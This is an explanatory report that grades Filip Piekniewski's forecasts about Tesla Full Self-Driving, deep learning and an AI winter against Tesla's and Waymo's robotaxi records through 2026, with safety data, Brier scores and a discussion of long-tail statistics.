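# Filip Piekniewski's predictions about Tesla Full Self-Driving and deep learning, and how they turned out

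## Who Piekniewski is and what he predicted

Filip Piekniewski is a computer vision researcher in San Diego who writes a blog about artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2016 he has argued there that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, cannot by itself produce a car that drives without human help. He also predicted that this failure would cause an AI winter, a collapse in AI funding and interest after the technology falls short of expectations. Many of his examples came from Tesla, the electric car maker run by Elon Musk, which has sold a product called Full Self-Driving (FSD) since 2016.

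Piekniewski comes from Toruń, Poland. His homepage lists a doctorate he defended at Warsaw University in 2009, a course he taught in Toruń on the mathematics of neuroscience, and several patents on spiking neural networks, which imitate the electrical pulses of brain cells. *Unsupervised Learning from Continuous Video in a Scalable Predictive Recurrent Network* (Piekniewski, Laurent and colleagues, 2016) proposed the Predictive Vision Model, a network that learns the regularities of the visible world by predicting raw video, with little or no need for human-labelled images. Several co-authors worked at Brain Corporation, a robotics company, and the group named self-driving cars among the model's intended uses.

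When Piekniewski became widely known in 2018, he worked for Koh Young Research America, according to the podcast Data Science at Home's *Get ready for AI winter* (2018). By November 2019 he had moved to Accel Robotics, a San Diego startup. Tech Brew's *Accel Robotics Closes SoftBank-Led $30M Series A* (2019) reported that December that Accel was developing shops without cashiers, in which cameras and sensors register what a customer takes from the shelf. The job gave him a commercial interest in a rival use of AI, which he did not hide. In May 2021 he told his readers that drivers would keep their jobs while cashiers would probably lose theirs, and in the same passage he advertised Accel's coming pilot projects. That forecast deserves some suspicion, but his doubts about cars are older than the job. His research is a more likely source of those doubts, since he had his own architecture to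 offer in place of the methods he criticized. He also expected an AI winter to hit everyone in the field, "even the whistleblowers like me".

### What "self-driving" means

Most discussions of autonomous driving, including *Autonomous Vehicles Do We Really Know The Risks* (2022), use the six levels in standard J3016 from SAE International, an engineers' association. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but a human must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the car watches the road itself under certain conditions and alerts a human to take over when those conditions are about to end. At Level 4 the car needs no human within set limits, such as a mapped service area (a geofence). At Level 5 it needs no human anywhere.

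The level depends on who is responsible for watching the road, not on how well the car drives. A car can go for an hour without anyone touching the wheel and still be Level 2, because the person in the driver's seat has to catch its mistakes.

Tesla has sold FSD on the promise of future capability. In 2016 Musk announced that every new Tesla would have the hardware for full self-driving and that the software would follow over the air. Tesla removed the option from its order pages in October 2018, calling it "confusing", and later brought it back. By 2021 selected owners had a test version, FSD Beta. Meanwhile, Tesla was telling California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the product was a Level 2 system. Piekniewski (2021) reproduced that correspondence with some glee in *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality*. *List of predictions for autonomous Tesla vehicles by Elon Musk* still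 put FSD at Level 2 as of January 2024. Tesla now calls the version that requires a watching driver FSD (Supervised), and in 2026 it used that name in its *Article 39* dashboard, a collection of evidence for European approval.

Musk has distinguished this product from an autonomous one. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing in Tesla's full self-driving* that in January 2025 Musk was aiming to launch an "unsupervised" FSD in Texas. A car is unsupervised if no person, on board or remote, is continuously responsible for watching the road. Piekniewski made much the same distinction in 2018, when he argued that cars under constant remote monitoring would prove nothing about autonomy, however many a company deployed.

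### The posts from 2016 to 2021

The record starts in November 2016 with *AI and the ludic fallacy*, in which Piekniewski argued that AI booms end when the technology moves from closed test problems to the real world. The title uses Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for the mistake of treating the real world like a game with known rules. In the 1960s, the real-world problem was translation from Russian. Around 2003, by Piekniewski's account, it was CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. He bet, without giving a date, that this time the self-driving car would "demolish the current AI hype". He meant only Level 5, because he thought nothing less could justify the money that companies had invested.

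From 2017 he also published a yearly commentary on California's disengagement reports. A disengagement occurs when a test car's autonomous mode is switched off because it failed or because safety required it. The commentaries are more measured than his other posts. In *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2018 update*, Piekniewski wrote that cars safer than human drivers would probably come, but that they would likely take years and need "groundbreaking discoveries", above all in AI. He promised to acknowledge it gladly when it happened. In the 2019 update, he conceded that disengagements were a poor stand-in for crashes and said he used them because nothing better existed.

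Piekniewski became known for *AI winter is well on its way*, an essay he published on 28 May 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. He argued that bigger networks were bringing smaller gains and that the failure showed most clearly in driving. His skepticism predated the essay, in which he linked to his 2016 post and presented the crashes as something he had long expected. He set no deadline for Tesla or for the winter. He compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, almost certain to come but impossible to time, and said only that it would come "perhaps sooner rather than later".

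The essay had well over 100,000 views within nine days, by Piekniewski's count in *AI winter addendum* (2018). By October, in the follow-up *AI winter* update (2018), he put the figure at nearly a quarter of a million and listed Bloomberg, Forbes, Politico and the BBC among the outlets that had picked it up. VentureBeat (2018) ran an edited reprint. *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, in Popular Science, cited him among the critics who thought deep learning had slowed. Readers argued about the essay on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. When darkhorse13 (2025) posted it to Hacker News again, a commenter complained of a formula in which the writer will "cherry-pick some disappointments".

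In the addendum, Piekniewski also corrected readers who thought he had said the hype was fading. He called hype a lagging indicator that stays high until the buyers run out, and he expected promoters to grow louder as the end came near. This may be true of bubbles, but it also means that a booming market cannot count against his forecast, at least for a period he did not specify.

He then returned to the subject about every six months. In the October 2018 update, he added a forecast about "software 2.0", the term that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, used for programs that people train instead of write. Piekniewski expected the idea to collapse, as the expert systems of the 1980s had.

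Piekniewski made his first dated forecast about Tesla a year after the famous essay, in *AI circus, mid 2019 update*, where he dismissed Musk's promise of a million robotaxis in 2020. *AI update, late 2019*, published that November, gave a fuller forecast that listed a series of years up to 2025 and made an exception for slow, heavily geofenced services. In that post he also disclosed that he worked at Accel, which had not yet announced its product.

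In April 2020 Piekniewski expected the economic damage of the pandemic to hit AI hard. A year later he admitted that the bust had "taken longer than I anticipated", but said he was still convinced it would come. This prediction is hard to score because he evidently had a date in mind but never published it. *Farcical Self-Delusion*, a long attack on FSD Beta from December 2021, was the angriest piece in his series on Tesla. He repeated there that the public's discovery of the failure would be the "final blow" to enthusiasm for AI. He was now slightly more careful about an AI winter, writing that the discovery would "potentially" cause one.

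| Date | Forecast, in paraphrase | Deadline? | Checkable outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | The failure of Level 5 cars will end the AI boom | None | Only with an agreed measure of the boom's end |
| February 2018 | Cars safer than humans will probably come, after years and new discoveries | None | Partly |
| May 2018 | An AI winter is coming | None | Only with an agreed definition of a winter |
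| October 2018 | "Software 2.0" will collapse like expert systems | None | Partly |
| May 2019 | Tesla will not have a million robotaxis in 2020 | End of 2020 | Yes |
| November 2019 | No fully autonomous Teslas in 2020, and most likely none through at least 2023 | End of each year | Yes |
| November 2019 | Nothing really usable by 2025 | 2025 | Yes, once "usable" has a meaning |
| November 2019 | Without a breakthrough, no self-driving cars for decades, except perhaps slow, heavily geofenced services | A few decades | Yes, if such cars arrive early; "breakthrough" is open to dispute |
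| May 2021 | Ride-hailing drivers will keep their jobs; cashiers probably will not | None | Partly |
| December 2021 | The exposure of FSD will end the enthusiasm for AI and may cause a winter | None | Only with an agreed definition of a winter |

### How to grade such forecasts

Piekniewski's predictions should be judged by their original wording, because later summaries, including a forecaster's own, tend to make them sound more definite. The main source is his blog, which can still be read and has posts at least as late as April 2024, when he published *Fat tails are weird*, on the statistics of rare events. His posts on X, where he writes as @filippie509, are much harder to recover and survive mainly where other people copied them. For example, *Some statistical problems with AI* (2022), on the blog New Savanna, reproduces an August 2022 thread on the same statistics. He may have made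 forecasts on X, or retracted some, in posts that are now lost, so the lack of a retraction on the blog does not show that he never made one.

The grader then has to decide what would count as right before looking at what happened. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did this when he answered the same promise of a million robotaxis. He proposed to count, on 31 December 2020, the Tesla taxis that had no human safety driver, took paying members of the public where they chose to go, and shared regular streets with ordinary traffic. He predicted there would be none. Brooks has also committed to reviewing all his dated predictions every year for 32 years, as he explained in Brooks (2020), *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*. Piekniewski reviewed his claims often but never wrote down a test like Brooks's, so others have to supply one. Under Brooks's first condition, a ride with an employee on board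 does not count as autonomous if the employee is there as a safety driver. The grader also has to decide whether "by 2025" means before the year begins or before it ends, since the forecast can be read either way.

The term "AI winter" needs a definition even more, because under a loose enough one, a winter can be found in almost any decade. *The prospect of an AI winter*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global investment in AI, and counts two so far, in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. That count does not include the bust that Piekniewski placed around 2003, so he was evidently using the term more loosely.

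The forecast should also be judged separately from the reasons behind it. Tesla could miss a date because of regulators, costs or its choice of sensors, and such a miss would be weak evidence about deep learning. Piekniewski could also be right about a weakness of neural networks and still get a date wrong, if engineers find a way around the weakness.

Last, a grader should ask whether Piekniewski's forecasts did better than a simple rule, which for Tesla is that Musk's deadlines slip. The Autopian's *Elon Musk Predicts Level 4 or 5 Full Self-Driving Later This Year* counts nine earlier promises, for years from 2014 to 2022, and a person could have bet against each of them without a theory of vision. Other people also rejected the prediction of a million robotaxis, including Brooks and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee, who offered to eat the cars if they appeared, according to The Next Web's *Why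 two world-renowned AI experts might have to eat a million Tesla* (2019). Piekniewski can earn more credit for forecasts that went further than the rule, such as how many years late Tesla would be and whether other companies would also fail.

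## How the Tesla forecasts turned out

Piekniewski was right about every Tesla date he named, through 2025. In January 2026, weeks after the last of those dates, Tesla first carried passengers with nobody else in the car. By December 2026 it had more than a thousand robotaxis, though some still had a driver. Much of his success came from disbelieving Elon Musk, so it helps to compare their dates.

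### Musk's deadlines and Piekniewski's answers

Musk was already predicting "complete autonomy" in December 2015, according to the list of his promises in *Tesla's Robotaxi Revolution!* (DSHR's Blog, 2025). His first well-known deadline was the end of 2017, for a demonstration in which a Tesla would drive itself from coast to coast. When that date passed, Musk said the trip would certainly happen by the summer of 2018. In August 2018 he told investors that it was no longer a priority and gave no new date. Piekniewski reviewed this history in October 2018, after both deadlines had passed, so this report does not count his comments as a forecast.

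Piekniewski did respond to Musk's promise of a million robotaxis before its deadline. Musk said in April 2019, at an event for investors, that the cars would be on the road in 2020. A month later Piekniewski wrote that the chances "are zero". In November 2019 he predicted "exactly zero" fully autonomous Teslas in 2020, and most likely also in 2021, 2022 and "at least 2023". He would not expect anything "really usable by 2025", he added, "and that is only given that somebody finally makes a scientific breakthrough". He probably meant that 2025 was the earliest plausible date for a usable car, and that even this would require a breakthrough. Without one, he expected to wait for decades.

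Musk repeated the 2020 promise in April 2020, but Tesla had no robotaxis by the end of the year. It did have FSD Beta, but users had to watch the road. (Piekniewski later dated its release to May 2021, which is probably too late, since he was already discussing a video by people with early access that same month.) FSD was still at Level 2 in January 2024, and a Level 2 car is not fully autonomous by any definition, so his forecasts for 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023 were all correct. The same forecast for 2024 would also have been correct, since Musk was still only aiming to launch an unsupervised version in January 2025, as Hetzner reported.

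### The robotaxi service of 2025

Tesla began selling rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. An employee rode in each car as a safety monitor. According to a reader's comment on Find Way's *Elon Musk claims Tesla robotaxis are now driving without safety monitors* (2026), the monitor sat in the passenger seat and could do little more than stop the car in its lane or open a door.

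Three weeks after the launch, on the day Musk enlarged the service area, a monitor had to stop a robotaxi that tried to drive over a railway crossing as a locomotive approached, and hold it until the train had passed. "The robotaxi did not see that," said the passenger, Joe Tegtmeyer, who was otherwise full of praise for the service. Fortune (2025) also quoted Elias Martinez, the host of a community project that tracks FSD's performance, who argued that the software was nowhere near safe enough for Tesla to remove the monitors.

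Musk was more optimistic, predicting on a July 2025 earnings call that Tesla's robotaxis would probably be available to about half of all Americans by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). By October he had lowered his target, saying Tesla would remove the safety drivers in at least parts of Austin by the end of the year and operate in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas, according to VectorShift's summary of that month's call.

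Tesla missed all of these targets. The service stayed limited to Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with employees on board in both, as Rallies' *Tesla Q3 EPS Tops Estimates, Insiders Sell $53.5M, Robotaxi Rollout Delayed* noted. The Bay Area operation was further from autonomy than Austin's because its employees sat at the wheel. In February 2026 Tesla told California's utilities regulator that the Bay Area cars used FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system that needs a licensed driver watching the road, according to an account that DSHR's Blog (2026) reproduced.

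Tesla's wording makes the 2025 record look better than it was. Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) listed a quarter of a million "unsupervised" miles in Austin by October. A monitor still rode in the cars then, so none of those miles were unsupervised under the definition used here.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 Musk announced that robotaxis in Austin were driving with "no safety monitor in the car", and Tesla's stock rose more than 4%. But a second Tesla was following the cars that people spotted, according to an Electrek report relayed in MishTalk's *Tesla FSD Taxi Remains a Joke*. AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?* reported that empty cars had picked up at least five customers, while most rides still had a monitor. In 2018 Piekniewski dismissed cars under constant remote monitoring, and by that standard a taxi followed by a second car would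 prove very little.

The service then grew more slowly than Tesla had planned. Unsupervised rides began in Dallas and Houston in April, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). Tesla had told investors in January that it would be in seven new metropolitan areas by the end of June. It reached Miami, Orlando and Tampa only in July, and was still preparing in Phoenix and Las Vegas. A Reuters report carried by CTV News (2026) described service areas away from the city centers, long waits and sometimes no cars. On the July earnings call, an analyst asked why Tesla still had dozens of vehicles rather than hundreds.

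By late August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, as Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported. On 3 September Tesla put the Cybercab into service there, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. An Associated Press story in ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026) gave the number of unsupervised Tesla robotaxis at that point as more than 200, in six cities. By 2 December the total fleet had passed 1,300, according to a crowd-sourced tracker that Kothari cited. That is still about 0.13% of the million that Musk promised for 2020. (A million robotaxis is now one of the targets in the pay package that shareholders approved for him in November 2025.)

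Even the number of Cybercabs in use is uncertain. Tesla had registered 1,107 in Texas by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them, according to Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). Some registered cars may be parked and unused, and riders will not have spotted every car in use.

None of this has reached the people who bought a Tesla for its promised autonomy. In October 2025 Musk was still saying that a software update would make millions of existing cars self-driving (CapEdge, *TSLA*, 2025). A footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that FSD (Supervised) requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla has also said that customers may get their own Cybercabs by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) pointed out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that they would not be able to use them.

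### Grading the 2025 forecast

Whether Piekniewski was right about 2025 depends on what "really usable" means. He did not define it, but there are three reasonable candidates.

| What counts as "really usable" | End of 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Level 5 Tesla, which needs no human anywhere | Did not exist | Does not exist |
| A customer's own Tesla that drives unsupervised | Did not exist | Does not exist |
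| A Tesla that carries passengers in a limited area with nobody else on board | Did not exist | Exists in at least six metropolitan areas |

Piekniewski was right on all three forecasts, whether "by 2025" means before the year began or before it ended. He would be wrong only if the Austin rides with a monitor on board counted. Counting them would be too generous to Tesla, because the monitor was there to step in when the software failed and did so at the railway crossing.

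Today the answer to the same question is different only for passenger rides in a limited area. The 2025 forecast stands because its deadline has passed, but if those rides count, it held by a month at most. The rides are stronger evidence against his next claim, that without a breakthrough self-driving cars would probably remain a pipe dream for "a few decades or more". He made an exception for slow, heavily geofenced services, such as one on a university campus. Tesla's service is geofenced, but a taxi fleet spread over six metropolitan areas goes well beyond a campus shuttle. His remaining defense is that someone has since made the breakthrough, which depends on how much weight one gives to Tesla's later change in how it builds FSD. If "anything" includes other companies' cars, Waymo's driverless taxis had already proved him wrong before 2025.

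Piekniewski deserves credit for predicting a long delay. Anyone could have said in 2019 that Musk would miss his date without knowing whether he would miss it by one year or ten. Piekniewski said full autonomy would take at least four years and anything usable more than five. Even the first short rides in Austin without a monitor came more than six years after he wrote that.

### A Brier score for the yearly forecasts

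The Brier score is a standard way to grade forecasts that come with probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Piekniewski gave no probabilities, so someone has to assume them. Suppose that "exactly zero" means a 1% chance of a fully autonomous Tesla in 2020, and that "most likely" none means a 20% chance in each of 2021, 2022 and 2023. The event never happened, so every outcome is 0 and his score is

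(0.01² + 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20²) / 4 = 0.030.

Someone who trusted Musk's dates and forecast 90% every year would score 0.81, while someone who forecast 5% every year only because Musk's dates slip would score 0.0025.

Piekniewski did far better than the believer and somewhat worse than the simple rule. The comparison with the rule means little, because it depends on the assumption that "most likely" meant a 20% chance of being wrong. If it meant 5%, his score falls to 0.0019 and he beats the rule. The four yearly forecasts are also close to one forecast made four times, since whatever kept Tesla from autonomy in 2021 was probably still there in 2022. It is impossible to tell from any score on these years whether he had insight into neural networks or a habit of betting against Musk.

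A forecaster who understood the technology should do better than the 5% rule in the year the streak ends, by seeing the change coming and raising the odds. If the 2026 rides count as full autonomy, the rule scores 0.90 for that year, and its average for 2020 to 2026 rises to 0.13. Piekniewski's year-by-year forecasts stopped at 2023, so nobody can say how he would have done.

### Did he underrate FSD?

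In October 2018 Piekniewski called Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, "a pretty impressive piece of engineering", but he did not think Tesla could safely deploy it as more than a "fancy cruise control". That was a fair description of a Level 2 product, but his later assessments were less fair. In May 2021 he considered it beyond doubt that Full Self-Driving (FSD) was a "pipe dream". That December, in the latest detailed statement about Tesla on his blog, he called FSD "comically far from being usable" and the approach behind it "essentially doomed". He described a game of whack-a-mole in which owners reported dangerous mistakes, Tesla presumably retrained its networks on them, and owners then found the same problems or new ones. He showed 20 recent failures, including cars turning into oncoming traffic or onto train tracks, and thought everybody would soon see through the product.

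Five years later, the public is still interested in FSD. The Tencent reporter 苏 (2026) wrote in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that FSD (Supervised) had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year before, and that nine EU countries allowed it. Owners had driven six billion miles with it by October 2025. Miles driven without a safety monitor are a better test of the technology. James (2026) noted in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla reported 380,000 of these in late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September. By the end of September the figure was close to two million. A doomed approach should not have got this far, so on this evidence Piekniewski underrated how much FSD could improve.

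It is much harder to say how safe FSD has become. The subscriptions show that people will pay for it, and the supervised miles show what the software and an attentive driver can do together, but neither figure shows how often drivers had to intervene. In December Tesla announced ten million autonomous robotaxi miles without saying whether they included rides with an employee on board. Even if none did, the total would be too small to compare death rates. AGI Friday's proposed test of Tesla's autonomy is whether private owners can nap in their cars with no more than one death per 100 million miles, which is ten times the robotaxi distance Tesla has announced.

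The crash data have similar gaps. Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, but this count is hard to interpret without knowing the miles driven and who was at fault. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported that Tesla's own data show driver assistance was engaged when a car crossed a median and killed a man, and that Tesla redacted part of the record.

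The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has several inquiries open. One concerns crashes of cars using FSD in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility. Another, described in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), began on the day of the Cybercab launch and examines how Tesla concluded that a car without a steering wheel or mirrors meets federal standards. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers a petition about speeding robotaxis. The petition is weak evidence so far because it rests on an allegation and three video links.

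Some of the old mistakes also persist. In August 2026, a driver said that the newest version of FSD had failed to stop at an active railway crossing and had nearly driven into a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). That was 13 months after the monitor in Austin had to stop a robotaxi at a crossing. Two incidents are too few to establish a failure rate, but they are the kind of basic perception error that Piekniewski complained about in 2021.

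## Why he thought driverless cars would fail, and whether the reasons held

Piekniewski expected driverless cars to fail because they would keep encountering situations missing from their training data. He was right that these situations are the hard part, and they still bring robotaxis to a halt. But he also thought they would confine driverless cars to slow local services, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has proved him wrong.

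### The argument in steps

Piekniewski began the argument in 2016 by writing that a self-driving car is a robot in an unrestricted environment, since "literally anything can happen in the middle of the road". Factory robots avoid the problem because engineers control their surroundings. He added that AI systems are statistical pattern matchers and can deal only with what they have seen before.

His point about the environment is true of roads in general, though a company can choose which roads it uses. His point about pattern matching is too strong, because a network that could handle only its own training images would be useless even on an ordinary day. The important question is how far a network generalizes, and in 2018 Piekniewski cited better evidence on this, including papers showing that slightly shifting or rotating a picture, or changing a single pixel, could make image classifiers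 fail. But those experiments used still pictures, while a car records an object in many frames and often with several sensors.

He then argued that the dangerous cases lie in a long tail of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Tesla hoped to cover the tail with data from its customers' cars. In 2019 Piekniewski listed reasons this might not work. People avoid odd situations when they drive, so the data contain too few of them. Training minimizes the total error over all examples, so the common ones can outweigh the rare ones. The tail also changes over time, partly because driverless cars change what happens on the road. He compared this to training a model on old stock prices and then going bankrupt trading real money. He thought simulation would not help either, because nobody can simulate a situation that nobody anticipated.

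Piekniewski concluded that a safe car needs to understand how the physical world produces these situations. Rare cases all look different, but they arise from common mechanisms, and a person who understands the mechanisms can cope with a new case. He thought that networks trained to predict what happens next, which he was researching himself, were probably the right direction. His claim that a car needs this understanding is the hardest part to test. Working driverless cars do not refute it, because a large network might learn some physics from driving data without being designed to. In that case he would be right about what a car needs but wrong that ordinary deep learning could not supply it.

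### The statistics of the long tail

Piekniewski made his clearest case against relying on more data in August 2022, in the thread on X that New Savanna reproduced. He compared well-behaved random numbers, such as people's heights, with fat-tailed ones, such as personal fortunes. A moderate sample of heights gives a good estimate of the average, but a single enormous fortune can throw off the estimate even after a great deal of sampling.

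For thin-tailed data, the error of an average over n observations shrinks in proportion to n^(-1/2), so an estimate ten times as accurate takes 100 times the data. A standard fat-tailed example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a value exceeds x is x^(-α) for x ≥ 1. The largest of n values will be around n^(1/α), because about one value in n exceeds that size. That value alone adds around n^(1/α)/n = n^(1/α - 1) to the average, and when α is between 1 and 2, the average's total error shrinks at roughly this rate.

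With α = 1.2, the error shrinks at a rate of about n^(-1/6), so an estimate ten times as accurate requires a million times the data. A million values will typically include one near 100,000, which alone shifts the average by 0.1.

| Pareto exponent α | Error shrinks roughly as | Data needed for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | n^(-1/2) | 100 times as much |
| 1.5 | n^(-1/3) | 1,000 times as much |
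| 1.2 | n^(-1/6) | 1 million times as much |
| 1.1 | n^(-1/11) | 100 billion times as much |
| 1 or less | The average does not exist | No amount is enough |

A similar calculation applies to the kinds of situation a car encounters, although the car does not need to estimate an average. Suppose the k-th most common kind occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(-1.2). After n situations, the training data will cover roughly the n^(1/1.2) most common kinds, and the chance that the next situation is of a new kind again shrinks as about n^(-1/6). If driving is like this, collecting more miles reduces surprises very slowly.

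But nobody in this argument has shown that driving has such a fat tail. Piekniewski called one "not inconceivable", asked his readers to assume it, and gave no estimate of the exponent, on which his argument depends. (The 1.2 above is only an illustration.) He also overstated the result when he wrote that the next corner case would almost certainly be unlike the earlier ones, however large the sample. With an exponent above 1, more data does help, though slowly. The calculation also assumes that each kind of situation must be learned separately, whereas a network that has learned to avoid a sofa on the road may well avoid a mattress too.

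### Stopping without recognizing

A car can also avoid the mattress without knowing what it is. Rare objects vary widely, but there are only a few sensible responses to them, and braking works for most. Piekniewski recognized this in his 2018 essay, where he criticized the Uber car that killed a pedestrian for taking seconds to identify what was ahead when it only had to avoid a collision. A year later he granted that lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, solved most of the obstacle avoidance that Tesla was attempting with AI.

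A company can further reduce the rare situations its cars must handle on their own by using detailed maps, a geofence that leaves out difficult roads, and remote staff who help when a car is stuck. In December 2021 Piekniewski replied that such cars would be "too safe". He said they would stop in front of anything challenging, people would learn to take advantage of them, and the service would be impractical.

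The cars do get stuck. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and stationary Waymos blocked busy intersections. In a statement quoted in Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Waymo said that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that these requests had piled up. The cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that on 4 July 2026 Waymos caused traffic jams lasting several hours across the north of the city.

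A harder problem for the stopping strategy is that a car may not realize it should stop. In November 2025 Brooks watched an empty Waymo try to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house while a long load stuck out of the back. He walked towards the car to make it retreat, but it came back twice more before turning around, he assumed with remote help. Several Waymos also drove into freeway sections closed for construction, and the company paused its freeway service in May 2026, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. One passenger wrote that his car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police, in a post reproduced in Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). A closed lane can be empty, so a car that looks only for solid obstacles will miss the danger the cones mark.

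Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles for a software update and returned to freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles after about two months, according to 630 KHOW's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). These failures fit Piekniewski's account of the long tail well, but they only delayed the service.

### How far Waymo has come

In June 2018 Piekniewski dismissed Waymo's tests without safety drivers because they took place in a quiet part of Phoenix with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour. In November 2019 he made his exception for slow, heavily geofenced services. In May 2021 he wrote that Waymo was in no position to expand beyond a few "joy-ride" suburbs, because its technology needed precise maps, good weather, clean sensors and a lot of maintenance.

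Waymo was carrying passengers in 14 cities by September 2026, when it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimated its fleet at more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, with smaller fleets elsewhere (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of service within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

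Piekniewski was clearly wrong about the suburbs and about low speeds. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Its cars had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

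He still has a point about geography and perhaps about weather. Waymo remains geofenced, and most of its cities rarely see heavy snow. Denver is the main exception, and this is the first winter of public service there.

### Whether the cars are safe

In the same December 2021 post, Piekniewski compared Tesla's FSD to Russian roulette. He argued that nobody sane would play for a dollar a shot, even with a thousand chambers, because a tiny probability of death outweighs many small wins. This is a good warning against judging a car by how many of its trips go well. But human drivers also risk death for small gains, so the useful comparison is between their crashes and the car's.

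Three studies have compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, and all favor the driverless cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two of them, by Kusano and colleagues, a team that includes Waymo employees. The earlier one covered 7.1 million miles and compared the crashes Waymo had to report to the federal government with human benchmarks. Waymo had 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The later study covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types. Waymo's advantage was largest in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

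The third study used insurance claims, which do not depend on Waymo's own crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in the same zip codes. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety aids, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

These results are strong evidence that the service is safer than human driving where it operates. They largely predate Waymo's freeway rides. They also measure the whole service, including maps and remote staff, so they do not show that a neural network could do as well alone. Nor can they settle whether the service causes fewer deaths, because human drivers would have had only two or three fatal crashes in Waymo's first 200 million miles. That estimate uses the human rate of about one death per 80 million miles given by the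 self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019).

In 2018 Piekniewski thought Waymo would be "done" if one of its cars hit and killed someone. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car struck him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo kept expanding, but this is a poor test of the forecast because the other car hit him first. The fate of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows that the worry was reasonable. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and the company was not entirely open about it. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

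### Remote help and money

The best defense of Piekniewski's view is that people still do part of the work. Brooks describes customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn the other way, and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. Piekniewski foresaw something like this in December 2021, when he asked what a driverless car would do about an open hood or mud on a camera.

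In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, made a similar point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested that companies had not removed the person from the car but "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admitted that he did not know the details of Waymo's system. He considered self-driving "nowhere near done" because of a "march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three nines in about five years. His view is more hopeful than Piekniewski's because it implies that steady work will eventually make the cars reliable enough.

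Piekniewski's 2018 objection would hold if remote staff were watching every car all the time. The San Francisco blackout suggests they are not. Brooks estimates that Waymo had perhaps a thousand cars on the road there, and the staff could not keep up when many of them sent requests for help at once. The cars therefore count as unsupervised. Brooks is stricter and does not consider them fully Level 4. According to him, the cars are believed to need help every few miles, but Waymo does not publish the figure.

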